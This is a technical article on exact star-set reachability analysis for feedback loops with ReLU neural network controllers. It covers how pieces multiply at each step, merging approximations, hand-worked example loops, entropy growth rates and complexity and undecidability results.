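# How exact star sets multiply in feedback loops with ReLU neural network controllers

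## Star sets, feedback loops and the splitting of a set at a ReLU

A neural network controller steers a physical system, called the plant, by reading measurements of its state at regular intervals and returning a command each time, such as a braking force. Before such a controller goes into a car or an aircraft, someone has to show that no permitted starting condition ends in a collision. Simulation tests one starting condition per run. Reachability analysis takes a whole set of starting conditions and computes every state the loop can reach after one step, two steps, and so on. When the plant obeys linear equations and the network uses ReLU neurons, this computation can be exact, but the exact answer comes in pieces, and the number of pieces can multiply from step to step.

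A ReLU neuron, short for rectified linear unit, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant and passes the sum on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With F standing for a network of such neurons, the loop is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),  u(k) = F(Cx(k)).

The vector x(k) holds the n state variables at control step k. The matrix C turns them into the measurements the network receives, u(k) is the command, and A and B describe how the plant's state changes from one step to the next. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) analysed a braking car of this form in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. The car's state is its distance to an obstacle and its speed. Given a set X(0) of initial states, an unsafe region and a number of steps K, they asked whether any state in X(0) leads into the unsafe region within K steps.

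The exact reachable set at each step contains all the states that the model can reach and no others. If we fix which neurons are on and which are off (the activation pattern), every ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Vincent and Schwager (2022) build on this fact in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*. Each pattern that occurs has its own polyhedron of inputs, and these polyhedra tile the input space. An affine map sends a convex set to a convex set, but the union of several such images is rarely convex. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) notes that, for the same kind of loop, the reachable sets are non-convex even when the initial set is a polyhedron. An exact analysis therefore has to carry a union of convex sets,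 called pieces.

### Stars

The data structure for a piece matters because the analysis will map and cut the piece thousands of times. A star is a triple (c, V, P). The centre c is a point in the state space, the columns of the matrix V are basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and the predicate P is a list of linear inequalities Dα ≤ d on a vector α of weights, called predicate variables. The star represents the set of all points c + Vα whose weights satisfy P. Stars came from the verification of large linear systems, and *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, brought them to neural networks. Any bounded convex polyhedron can be written as a star with the origin as centre, the unit vectors as basis, and the polyhedron's own inequalities as the predicate.

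An exact analysis of a ReLU network relies mostly on two operations that take little computation on a star. An affine map y = Wx + b turns (c, V, P) into (Wc + b, WV, P), which takes one matrix product and leaves the inequalities in P unchanged. Intersecting the star with a half-space hᵀx ≤ g keeps c and V and adds one row to P, (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc. Both rules follow from substituting c + Vα for x. Finding the range of a coordinate over the star takes two linear programs, which minimise and maximise it over the weights α. The star is empty exactly when no α satisfies P, which one more linear program can check.

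A polytope is more commonly described as an intersection of half-spaces. This form is as easy to cut as a star, but it is easy to map only if the matrix has an inverse, and the matrix that sets a coordinate to zero has none. The image is then a projection, and describing it with half-spaces requires finding its facets. *On Computing the Shadows and Slices of Polytopes* (2008) proves that this problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm is unlikely. A star represents the projection without computing its facets. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) calls the same form an AH-polytope and points out that converting it back to half-spaces may take exponential effort, but the exact analysis never needs this conversion.

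### One neuron

Take the star with centre (1, 0), basis vectors (2, 1) and (0, 1), and weights α₁ and α₂ that each run from −1 to 1. Its points are (1 + 2α₁, α₁ + α₂), which form a parallelogram with corners (−1, −2), (−1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 2). Suppose a ReLU acts on the first coordinate.

The analysis first computes the range [l, u] of the neuron's input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on everywhere and the star is unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off everywhere, and a single affine map sets the coordinate to zero. Here the two linear programs return l = −1 and u = 3. Because this range crosses zero, the neuron is a crossing neuron, and no single affine map describes its effect on the set.

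So the analysis splits the star at the plane where the input is zero. The positive half gains the inequality α₁ ≥ −½ and passes through unchanged. The negative half gains α₁ ≤ −½, then the zeroing map replaces its centre with (0, 0) and both its basis vectors with (0, 1). This collapses the parallelogram to the segment from −2 to ½ on the vertical axis. The plane itself can belong to both halves because, as Vincent and Schwager observe, the output there is zero whether the neuron is counted as on or off.

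A second ReLU acting on the second coordinate, α₁ + α₂, splits both halves again, because that coordinate crosses zero in each. It ranges from −1.5 to 2 over the positive half and from −2 to 0.5 over the negative half. The two neurons turn one star into four, each with the four original inequalities and two new ones.

A layer of neurons is a sequence of such steps, and each layer passes its whole list of stars to the next. Since the stars do not interact, processor cores can work on them in parallel. Tran and colleagues compute the input ranges once per layer, before the first split, which affects any count of pieces. A later neuron's input may cross zero over the whole star but keep one sign over one of its halves, and splitting that half produces an empty star, which an emptiness check removes. In *NNV*, the paper on the MATLAB tool that implements these methods, Tran, Yang and colleagues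 (2020) avoid further linear programs by first estimating the ranges from the bounds on the predicate variables alone.

### Closing the loop exactly

At each control step, the plant's next state is Ax + Bu, where u is the command that the network outputs for state x. An analysis that keeps the states and commands in separate sets loses this pairing, so it must combine every state with every command. The result is an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and may also contain unreachable ones.

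The exact algorithm that Tran and colleagues gave for the loop avoids this by never changing the predicate variables. Start with a state star (c, V, P). Its measurements form the star (Cc, CV, P), with the same weights. The network turns this into L output stars (c̃ⱼ, Ṽⱼ, P̃ⱼ). Splits only ever add rows to a predicate, so each P̃ⱼ contains all the inequalities of P, plus those that select the states for which the controller follows one particular activation pattern. A given α that satisfies P̃ⱼ therefore picks out a state c + Vα and also the command c̃ⱼ + Ṽⱼα that belongs to it. The next state set is the union of the stars

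(Ac + Bc̃ⱼ, AV + BṼⱼ, P̃ⱼ),  j = 1, …, L.

The algorithm repeats this for every state star and passes the combined list to the next control step. The network step and the plant step are both exact, so by induction the whole computation is exact.

The parallelogram shows how much precision comes from keeping each state paired with its command. Suppose the controller reads only the first coordinate, y, and issues u = −ReLU(y), and the plant adds u to y and leaves the second coordinate alone. Where y is positive, the command is −(1 + 2α₁), which cancels y. The command is zero where y is negative, so after one step the first coordinate lies between −1 and 0. Without the pairing, any y in [−1, 3] could be added to any command in [−3, 0], which gives [−4, 3], an interval seven times as wide. Tran and colleagues attribute the loose results of earlier polyhedron-based methods, in which the error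 fed back into the controller at every step, to this lost relationship.

Keeping the variables also makes it possible to trace a piece back to its starting states, because its weights are still those of the initial star after any number of steps. Combining the piece's predicate with the initial centre and basis gives the set of starting states that end up in that piece. If the piece intersects the unsafe region, adding the region's inequalities to the predicate narrows this set to the starting states that cause the violation. Repeating this for every piece gives all the counterexamples, whereas a simulation would find them one at a time.

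### How many pieces there can be

Each of the N neurons in a network can at most double the number of stars, so the exact output of one network call has at most on the order of 2^N stars, as Tran and colleagues state in a lemma. They also show that the number of inequalities in each star grows only linearly with N.

The growth factor of a control step is the number of pieces after the step divided by the number before it. Each piece passes through the network separately, so the growth factor is at most 2^N, and K steps from a single initial star give at most 2^(NK) pieces. Vincent and Schwager point out that if a ReLU network maps each state to the next, applying it K times is equivalent to applying one network made of K copies in sequence. The linear part of the plant adds no splits, so K steps of the loop can split a set at as many neurons as one pass through a network with NK neurons.

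Each piece stays small. A star that starts with p inequalities in m variables has at most p + NK inequalities after K steps, still in m variables. Checking it against an unsafe region bounded by s half-spaces takes one linear program with at most p + NK + s inequalities, which is routine for a modern solver. The problem is the number of pieces, which for a controller with a single ReLU neuron already has an upper bound of 2^50, about 10^15, after fifty steps.

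Typical loops can be expected to produce far fewer pieces than this upper bound, partly because a neuron splits a set only if its input crosses zero on that set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), which uses a related set representation, counts the crossing neurons over all steps and notes that their number depends on the size of the initial set, the network and the number of steps. Also, in a space of few dimensions, the planes of many neurons cannot cut every piece into every combination of on and off. For a single network with N neurons and input dimension n, Vincent and Schwager cite N^n as a better empirical estimate than 2^N. Their example, a random network with two inputs and twenty hidden neurons, has 166 affine regions, compared with an estimate of 400 and a worst case of 2^20, or just over a million.

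If the same estimate held for the loop laid out as one long network, the number of pieces would grow like (NK)^n, a polynomial in the number of steps. It is not guaranteed to hold, because the long network repeats the same weights at every step, and a plant that repeatedly stretches each piece across the same plane could keep causing splits. The next section uses small loops to test how close the number of pieces can get to the upper bound. The literature on loops mostly describes the growth in words. Tran and colleagues write that "the number of state sets increases quickly over time", and Jiang (2023), in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, calls the increase exponential. Neither proves that a given loop must have this problem.

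### Three cheaper sets

One can save work either by avoiding the splits inside the network or by merging the pieces afterwards, replacing several of them with one set that contains them all.

The approximate star avoids the split. For a crossing neuron with input x in [l, u], it introduces a new predicate variable y for the output, and three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The true output, plotted against x, is a line with a kink at zero, and the inequalities enclose it in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). In the running example, the third inequality is y ≤ 1.5 + 1.5α₁. At x = 0, where the true output is 0, the triangle allows values up to 0.75. The pseudocode in the original star paper has the wrong constant for the third inequality, but Jiang gives the correct one. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation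 functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) describes the triangle as the tightest convex relaxation available for a ReLU, which is true when each neuron is treated separately. Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can be tighter, but they often need exponentially many constraints.

The network maps one input star to one output star, which in the worst case has N more variables and 3N more inequalities. A loop that carries the same star through K steps can therefore accumulate NK variables and 3NK inequalities. The linear programs that determine l and u take most of the computation time and grow accordingly, but this growth is polynomial.

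The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains a given union, and so it is the tightest result that merging into one convex set can deliver. Its cost depends on how one writes the sets down. For two polytopes in half-space form, *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) lists the problem as NP-hard, and Tran and colleagues reject the convex hull for their loop as too expensive on the ground that stars are polyhedra. This seems too pessimistic. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) gives an explicit formula for the hull of two constrained zonotopes, which are close relatives of stars, and the size of the result grows only linearly with the dimension and the number of constraints. A similar formula works for two bounded, non-empty stars. Every point of their hull has the form

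λc₁ + V₁β₁ + (1 − λ)c₂ + V₂β₂,

with D₁β₁ ≤ λd₁, D₂β₂ ≤ (1 − λ)d₂ and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1. All of these conditions are linear in the unknowns λ, β₁ and β₂, so the hull is itself a star, and writing it down takes almost no computation. The catch is that the merged star has all the variables and inequalities of both parts. If one merges a thousand pieces this way, the single star that results is about as bulky as the thousand were together, and finding a compact description of it brings the hard problem back.

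The interval hull is the smallest box with sides along the axes that contains the union. Computing it takes two linear programs per piece for each coordinate, and the smallest minimum and largest maximum over all pieces give the box's bounds in that coordinate. The next step then starts from a single star with n variables and 2n inequalities, however many pieces there were before. In the faster version of their loop algorithm, Tran and colleagues analyse the network exactly within each control step, including the splits, and then replace the resulting pieces with this box. A step can still produce up to 2^N pieces, but they don't carry over to the next, so the upper bound for the whole run falls from 2^(NK) to K times 2^N. Because the box has new predicate variables, it loses any relation between the coordinates and the link from each piece back to its starting states.

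After one control step of the running example, the exact set of next states is a parallelogram of area 2 together with a line segment. Its convex hull has area 2.75, and its interval hull has area 4. The approximate star equals the convex hull here because only one neuron is involved and the weights range over a square. With several crossing neurons, it is generally looser than the hull. Both the approximate star and the convex hull contain states that the loop cannot reach from any starting state, such as (−0.5, 1).

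### What each kind of answer establishes

If the exact reachable sets avoid the unsafe region for all K steps, the model is safe for those steps. If one of them touches the region, the model is unsafe, because a real trajectory leads to every state in an exact set. An over-approximation, such as a box, also proves safety if it misses the unsafe region, but if it touches the region, the overlap may contain only unreachable states. Tran and colleagues built the NNV tool around this distinction. Its exact solvers return "safe", or "unsafe" with a set of counterexamples. Its over-approximate solvers return "safe" or "uncertain". In the uncertain case, the tool runs simulations to look for a real violation, and the result stays uncertain if it finds none.

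An exact answer is only as accurate as the model's matrices A and B, and it covers only the K steps analysed. NNV analyses loops exactly only for linear plants in discrete time, so the result leaves out what happens between control steps. The safety condition can also make the verdict inconclusive, even when the reachable sets are exact. For the braking car, Tran and colleagues check a time-to-collision formula that is nonlinear in the state and bound its values by an interval, so their check can return only "safe" or "uncertain".

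Star sets are still used for both kinds of analysis. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes NNV as computing exact or over-approximate star sets layer by layer, including for control loops. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool's latest version, which adds a mode based on conformal inference, a statistical method, for problems where deterministic analysis is intractable. This mode scales to larger networks, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

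## Three small loops computed by hand

Loop 1 has only one state variable and one neuron, but it reaches the upper bound of 2^(NK) pieces for N neurons and K control steps. Loop 2 is the same size, but its set stops splitting after the first step. Loop 3 shows how much merging can increase the area of an exact set. In all three loops, the controller reads the state directly, and x⁺ denotes the state one control step after x.

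### Loop 1: the stars double at every step

The plant is x⁺ = 2x − 4u, the controller is u = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the initial set is the interval [0, 1]. When x is below 0.5, the neuron is off and the state doubles. Above 0.5, the command is x − 0.5, so the next state is 2x − 4(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x. Together these two pieces form the tent map, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

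Take the star with centre 0, basis vector 1 and predicate 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, so that α is the starting state itself. The neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the analysis splits the star at α = ½. This gives a star with state 2α for α between 0 and ½, and a star with state 2 − 2α for α between ½ and 1. Both cover the whole interval [0, 1] again, so the neuron's input crosses zero on both, and the second step turns two stars into four:

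| Starting states | Neuron at step 1 | Neuron at step 2 | State after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | off | off | 4α |
| ¼ to ½ | off | on | 2 − 4α |
| ½ to ¾ | on | on | 4α − 2 |
| ¾ to 1 | on | off | 4 − 4α |

The same thing happens at every later step. If a star's state moves from one end of [0, 1] to the other as α crosses an interval, it passes 0.5 at the interval's midpoint. Splitting there gives two stars, each with half the range, and the plant stretches both back to [0, 1]. The loop therefore has 2^k stars after k steps (1,024 after ten), which is the upper bound for a single neuron.

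The reachable set is [0, 1] at every step. All 1,024 stars are copies of this interval, so their interval hull is exact, and an analysis that merges stars after each step never holds more than two. The approximate star also gives the exact set here. Its triangle allows any command y between max(0, x − 0.5) and x/2, so the next state 2x − 4y can be anything from 0 to its true value. Over the whole interval, these values cover exactly [0, 1]. After ten steps, the result is one star with eleven predicate variables.

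One merged interval is enough to show that the state never exceeds 1, but the 1,024 exact stars can also identify every starting state that leads to x ≥ 0.9 at step ten. Those starting states form 512 separate intervals, each about 0.0002 wide. The merged interval can't identify them because it no longer records which starting states lead to which values of x.

### Loop 2: one split and no more

The plant is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.25u, the controller is u = ReLU(x), and the initial set is [−1, 1]. Each step multiplies a negative state by 0.5 and a positive state by 0.75. The first step splits the set at zero, which gives the stars [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.75]. Neither star splits again, because states never change sign and the neuron therefore stays off on the negative star and active on the positive one. After k steps the stars are [−0.5^k, 0] and [0, 0.75^k]. The growth factor is 2 at the first step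 and 1 at every later step.

Shrinking often stops splitting. If each step brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor, the reachable set closes in on a single equilibrium. If that equilibrium is not on any neuron's splitting plane, the whole set will eventually be on one side of every plane, and no star will split again. In Loop 2 the equilibrium, x = 0, is on the splitting plane, and splitting stops only because no state changes sides. With two state variables, a shrinking loop whose equilibrium is on a splitting plane can split forever, as an example in the discussion of entropy below shows.

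### Loop 3: two stars that no convex set can replace

The state now has two variables, p and q, with p⁺ = p, q⁺ = u and u = ReLU(p). The initial set is the segment with p between −1 and 1 and q = 0, which is a star with one predicate variable, α = p. After one step, the points with α ≤ 0 stay at (α, 0), and those with α ≥ 0 move to (α, α). The exact reachable set is a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). Two stars describe it, and they never split again because p never changes.

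The bent line has area 0. Its convex hull is the triangle with corners at the three points just named, which has area 0.5. The approximate star is the same triangle, since its inequalities for l = −1 and u = 1 are q ≥ 0, q ≥ p and q ≤ (p + 1)/2. The interval hull is the box with −1 ≤ p ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 1, which has area 2.

These differences can determine whether a safety proof succeeds. Suppose the unsafe region is p ≤ −0.5 and q ≥ 0.4. The triangle proves safety because it reaches only q = 0.25 at p = −0.5, but the box overlaps the region and so cannot prove safety. If the unsafe region is p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0.3, the triangle overlaps it too, and only the two exact stars prove safety.

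So the number of stars is a poor guide to how much precision merging them will lose. Loop 1 produces a thousand stars that one interval can replace exactly. Loop 3 produces only two, but any convex set that contains both also contains unreachable states.

### Each star is one activation sequence

In the table for Loop 1, each star has its own record of when the neuron was on or off, and the same is true of every loop that the exact algorithm analyses. Each split fixes whether one neuron is on or off at one step, and a neuron whose input does not cross zero is either on throughout the star or off throughout it. After k steps, a star therefore contains exactly the starting weights for which the loop runs through one particular sequence of k activation patterns.

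Each starting state produces one such activation sequence, so the stars' predicates partition the initial set, except that points on a splitting plane may belong to both sides. If the analysis discards empty stars and does not merge stars, the number of stars after k steps equals the number of activation sequences of length k that starting states can produce. This number never falls as k grows, because every sequence of length k continues to at least one of length k + 1.

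In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) make the corresponding observation for a single call of a network. They define an activation region as the set of inputs that share a pattern, so there are as many regions as patterns. They count a neuron as off when its input is exactly zero, so no network input belongs to two regions.

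The number of sequences is easy to confuse with two other numbers. One is the number of affine pieces in the function that takes a starting state to the state k steps later. The other is the smallest number of convex sets whose union is the reachable set. After ten steps, the three loops compare as follows:

| | Stars | Affine pieces of the ten-step function | Fewest convex sets for the reachable set |
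|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Loop 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Loop 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stars can also outnumber affine pieces, because different activation patterns can give the same affine function. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with two inputs and six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Seven activation patterns occur, five of them on regions with positive area, but four convex regions are enough to describe the function, which has only three linear pieces. They found six definitions of a "linear region" in the literature and proved that the counts always come in the same order, with activation regions the most numerous, so published region counts are comparable only if they use the same definition.

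Finding the smallest exact list of convex sets to carry to the next step is hard even in the plane. *Covering Polygons is Even Harder* (Abrahamsen, 2021) proves that deciding whether k convex polygons can have a given polygon as their union is ∃ℝ-complete. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Since one can cut any polygon into triangles and write each triangle as a star, finding the shortest exact replacement for a list of stars is at least as hard as this covering problem. Approximations exist, and *Peeling Rotten Potatoes for a Faster Approximation of Convex Cover* (2026) develops a faster one for polygons, including those with holes.

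A more modest way to reduce the number of stars is to drop any star that another star contains. In Loop 1 this would leave a single star at each step, and checking containment is easy there because the stars are intervals. The check becomes hard in many dimensions. Even for zonotopes, which are stars whose weights each range over their own interval independently, it is coNP-hard, a known result restated in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025).

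### How many sequences one layer and many steps allow

For the neurons of a single layer, there is an exact limit on the number of regions that their splitting planes can make. In two dimensions the planes are lines, and one can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. The j-th line meets the earlier lines in at most j − 1 points, which divide it into at most j segments. Each segment cuts one existing region in two, so the line adds at most j regions. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, whereas twenty neurons have 2^20 conceivable patterns. In n dimensions, N planes make at most

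C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i planes out of N. For a fixed n this grows like N^n. The n that matters is the dimension of the initial set, since all the splitting takes place in the space of the predicate variables. In Loop 3, for example, n is 1 although the state has two variables.

At the next control step, the same bound applies to each star separately. With a two-dimensional initial set, a controller with one layer of twenty neurons can therefore multiply the number of stars by up to 211 at every step, which allows about 10^23 stars after ten steps. The cruder bound 2^(NK) gives about 10^60, but both bounds grow exponentially with the number of steps. Froese and colleagues give a general bound for deep networks. With d inputs and H hidden layers of at most w neurons each, the number of regions is at most of the order of w^(Hd).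 Every control step increases H by the number of hidden layers in the controller.

*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) cites a lower bound by Montúfar according to which the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth but only polynomially with its width. Depth also appears in the exponent when network size is measured in weights and biases instead of neurons. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) shows that a ReLU network with d inputs, T hidden layers and Λ parameters has at most C·Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉) regions, where the constant C depends on d and T.

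Loop 1 shows that the number of stars can grow exponentially even though a loop uses the same weights at every step. After ten steps it has 1,024 stars, while the estimate (NK)^n from the previous section would give ten. The tent map is also a standard example in the theory of deep learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it to explain Telgarsky's theorem that a deep network repeating one small module produces a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth, which a much shallower network would need exponentially many neurons to approximate. A feedback loop produces the same kind of repetition just by running for more steps. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, note that the exponential cost of star sets for one call "compounds with each additional time step", and propose controllers with a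 polynomial bound for a single step. Loop 1 shows that a small bound per step is not enough for a long run, since its star count grows exponentially with a factor of only 2 per step.

### Entropy as a growth rate

For loops with one state variable, the theory of dynamical systems has a name for the growth rate of the number of stars. The topological entropy of a map measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with time. For a continuous map f from an interval to itself that rises and falls finitely many times, Misiurewicz and Szlenk proved that the entropy is

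h(f) = lim (1/k) log₂ c(f^k)  as k → ∞,

where f^k is the map applied k times, and c counts the fewest intervals on each of which this k-step map only rises or only falls. Buzzi (2007), in *Maximal Entropy Measures for Piecewise Affine Surface Homeomorphisms*, credits them with an equivalent formula that counts the possible sequences of regions a trajectory can visit. If the regions are those of the activation patterns, these are the activation sequences. A one-variable loop that starts from the whole interval therefore has roughly 2^(hk) stars after k steps.

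Bu, Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy*, compute the entropy of tent maps with any slope a up to 2. As a feedback loop, such a map is x⁺ = ax − 2a·ReLU(x − 0.5), and Loop 1 is the case a = 2. The entropy is zero for a ≤ 1 and log₂ a for larger slopes, so Loop 1 has an entropy of one bit per step. This is consistent with the fact that learning whether the ReLU is on or off at each further step halves the interval that contains the starting state.

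With a = 1.5, the formula predicts that the number of stars eventually grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step. Counting by hand from [0, 1] gives 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 38, 60, 92, 142 and 216 stars after steps 1 to 10, and the last growth factor is 1.52. The growth is slower than in Loop 1 because no state exceeds 0.75 after the first step, so some stars lie entirely above 0.5 and are not split at the next step. With a ≤ 1, no state exceeds 0.5 after the first step, and the number of stars stays at two.

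Zero entropy rules out exponential growth but not slower growth. Bu and colleagues also bound the entropy from above. If a ReLU network with l layers of at most m neurons computes the whole step of a one-variable loop, the entropy is at most l(1 + log₂ m). In the long run, the number of stars therefore grows by a factor of at most (2m)^l per step. For two layers of ten neurons, this limit is 400, compared with 2^20 possible activation patterns.

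The link between entropy and the number of stars weakens in higher dimensions. Buzzi proves the formula for piecewise affine maps of a surface that are continuous and have a continuous inverse. But there are continuous maps of surfaces without an inverse, and invertible ones in three dimensions, for which the number of sequences grows strictly faster than the entropy predicts. Feedback loops with ReLU controllers often have no inverse, and a small change to Loop 1 turns it into an example:

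p⁺ = p/4,  q⁺ = q/2 − u,  u = ReLU(q − p/2).

The initial set is the triangle 0 ≤ q ≤ p ≤ 1. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that the ratio r = q/p obeys r⁺ = 2r − 4·ReLU(r − 0.5), which is Loop 1, so the number of stars doubles at every step. In the initial triangle, the stars are thin wedges that meet at the origin. Each step also reduces the distance between any two states to less than three quarters of its previous value, and every trajectory converges to the origin, so the entropy is zero. After ten steps, the analysis holds 1,024 copies of the same triangle, which is about a millionth across.

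In *Entropy via multiplicity*, Kruglikov and Rypdal attribute this kind of growth to angular expansion, in which the map spreads directions apart even while it shrinks lengths. Here p shrinks to a quarter and q only to a half, so the angles between directions near the p-axis grow. For two-dimensional maps, they prove that the growth rate of the number of pieces meeting at a point is at most the difference between the largest and smallest rates of stretching. For this loop, the bound corresponds to a factor of ½ ÷ ¼ = 2 per step, which the loop attains.

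Many controllers are meant to bring a system to rest at an equilibrium. If splitting planes pass through that equilibrium, even a stable loop can produce too many stars for an exact analysis. In this example, moving the plane slightly, with u = ReLU(q − p/2 − 0.01), stops all splitting after the fourth step. In general, an engineer can't determine the entropy before starting an analysis. *On the computability properties of topological entropy* (2019) cites a result that the entropy of iterated piecewise affine maps is uncomputable.

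### The difficulty of a single network call

The number of stars measures the work of one algorithm, and a better algorithm might avoid listing them. But even for a single call to a ReLU network, deciding whether some input in a given polyhedron leads to an output in another given polyhedron is NP-complete, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues published this result, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with just one layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the proof to networks in which every activation is a ReLU.

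These proofs need networks with arbitrarily many inputs because they give each variable in a logical formula its own input, but many controllers read only a few measurements. Froese and colleagues show that for a fixed number of inputs d and a fixed number of layers, listing all regions and solving linear programs on each takes polynomial time, with an exponent equal to the number of hidden layers times d. They also prove that this brute-force method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

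A loop that runs for many steps resembles a deep network, but it repeats its weights, so the result about depth does not carry over directly. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) place all the layers of a deep network side by side in one wide layer and let the loop feed each old layer's output to the next. A loop with fixed weights can then compute one layer of the deep network per control step. Applying this construction to the hard networks with a single input shows that reachability in a given number of steps is NP-hard even when the initial set is a line segment, though the construction needs many state variables.

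Predicting the number of stars without computing them is no easier. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof uses planes that all pass through the origin, so it also applies to counting the regions inside any box around the origin. With two or more hidden layers, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the count to within an exponential factor. For some of the definitions, however, an algorithm can count the regions exactly using polynomial memory, because it can check them one after another without storing them.

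### Unbounded time

When the number of control steps is fixed, the exact star algorithm always terminates, so the safety question is decidable. Without a limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every loop. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for ReLU controllers, even with a plant whose next state is simply the controller's command.

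The proof builds a network that simulates a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose program can only increase a counter, decrease it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. The three state variables hold the current line number and the two counters, and each control step executes one instruction. The loop reaches the target set exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. A network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights is enough. One hidden layer is also enough if it can be arbitrarily wide.

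The initial set in this proof is a single state, so the loop has one activation sequence and an exact analysis tracks one star at every step. Each step is easy to compute, but there is no general way to know how many steps are needed, so the problem is undecidable even though the stars never multiply. Computing step after step will eventually reveal a reachable target, but it may never end if the target is unreachable.

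For general piecewise affine maps, whether or not they come from a neural network, reachability over unbounded time is undecidable in two or more dimensions. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) contrasts this with bounded time, where deciding whether one given point reaches another is P-complete and so takes polynomial time. Whether reachability over unbounded time is decidable in one dimension is unknown, even for maps with just two pieces (*Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps*, 2023), and *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) still lists the question as open.

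These general results allow maps that jump at the boundary between two pieces, whereas a linear plant with a ReLU controller always gives a continuous map. Even for continuous piecewise affine maps in three dimensions, no algorithm can decide whether every trajectory settles at the origin. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) recalls a proof of this and extends the result to controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each step.

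Additional structure can make the problem decidable again. Varonka and Watanabe (2025), in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, give an algorithm for two-dimensional maps that arise from planning problems with random outcomes. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that polynomial memory is enough to decide reachability for systems in which arbitrarily small disturbances do not change what is reachable.

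## Automatic emergency braking: fifty steps with exact and merged stars

The number of pieces grew in the same way in analyses that used polytopes in half-space form, a year before it did with stars. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, found exact analysis of a feedback loop intractable over long runs and replaced the pieces with their convex hull after every control step. In 2019, Tran and colleagues analysed an automatic emergency brake with a trained controller for fifty steps, once keeping every star and once merging the stars into a box after each step. Their run times show how much longer the analysis takes when it keeps every star.

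### A convex hull after every step

The 2018 example has two state variables and two modes:

x(k+1) = Aᵢx(k) + Bᵢu(k),

where i alternates between 1 and 2. Because this schedule is fixed, the switching itself never splits a set. The controller has four hidden ReLU neurons and returns a command with two components. In the initial set both state variables lie between −1 and 1, and in the unsafe region both lie between 3 and 5.

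For each polytope that enters a layer, the algorithm goes through every activation pattern, finds the inputs that produce it and applies the matching affine map. A layer of four neurons has 16 patterns, and a layer of fifty has about 10^15, most of which no input produces. The star algorithm avoids this enumeration by taking one neuron at a time and splitting only at crossing neurons, but it ends up with as many non-empty pieces. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) states that the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case, and describes stars as a more efficient representation within the same framework.

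Xiang and colleagues give no polytope counts and say only that the number rises rapidly with the number of steps. With one convex hull per step, they proved the loop safe for five steps. Over ten steps, the hulls overlapped the unsafe region, so the result was uncertain, although none of 400 simulated trajectories entered that region. The trajectories started from a grid with a spacing of 0.1, so a starting state between the grid points could still lead to the unsafe region.

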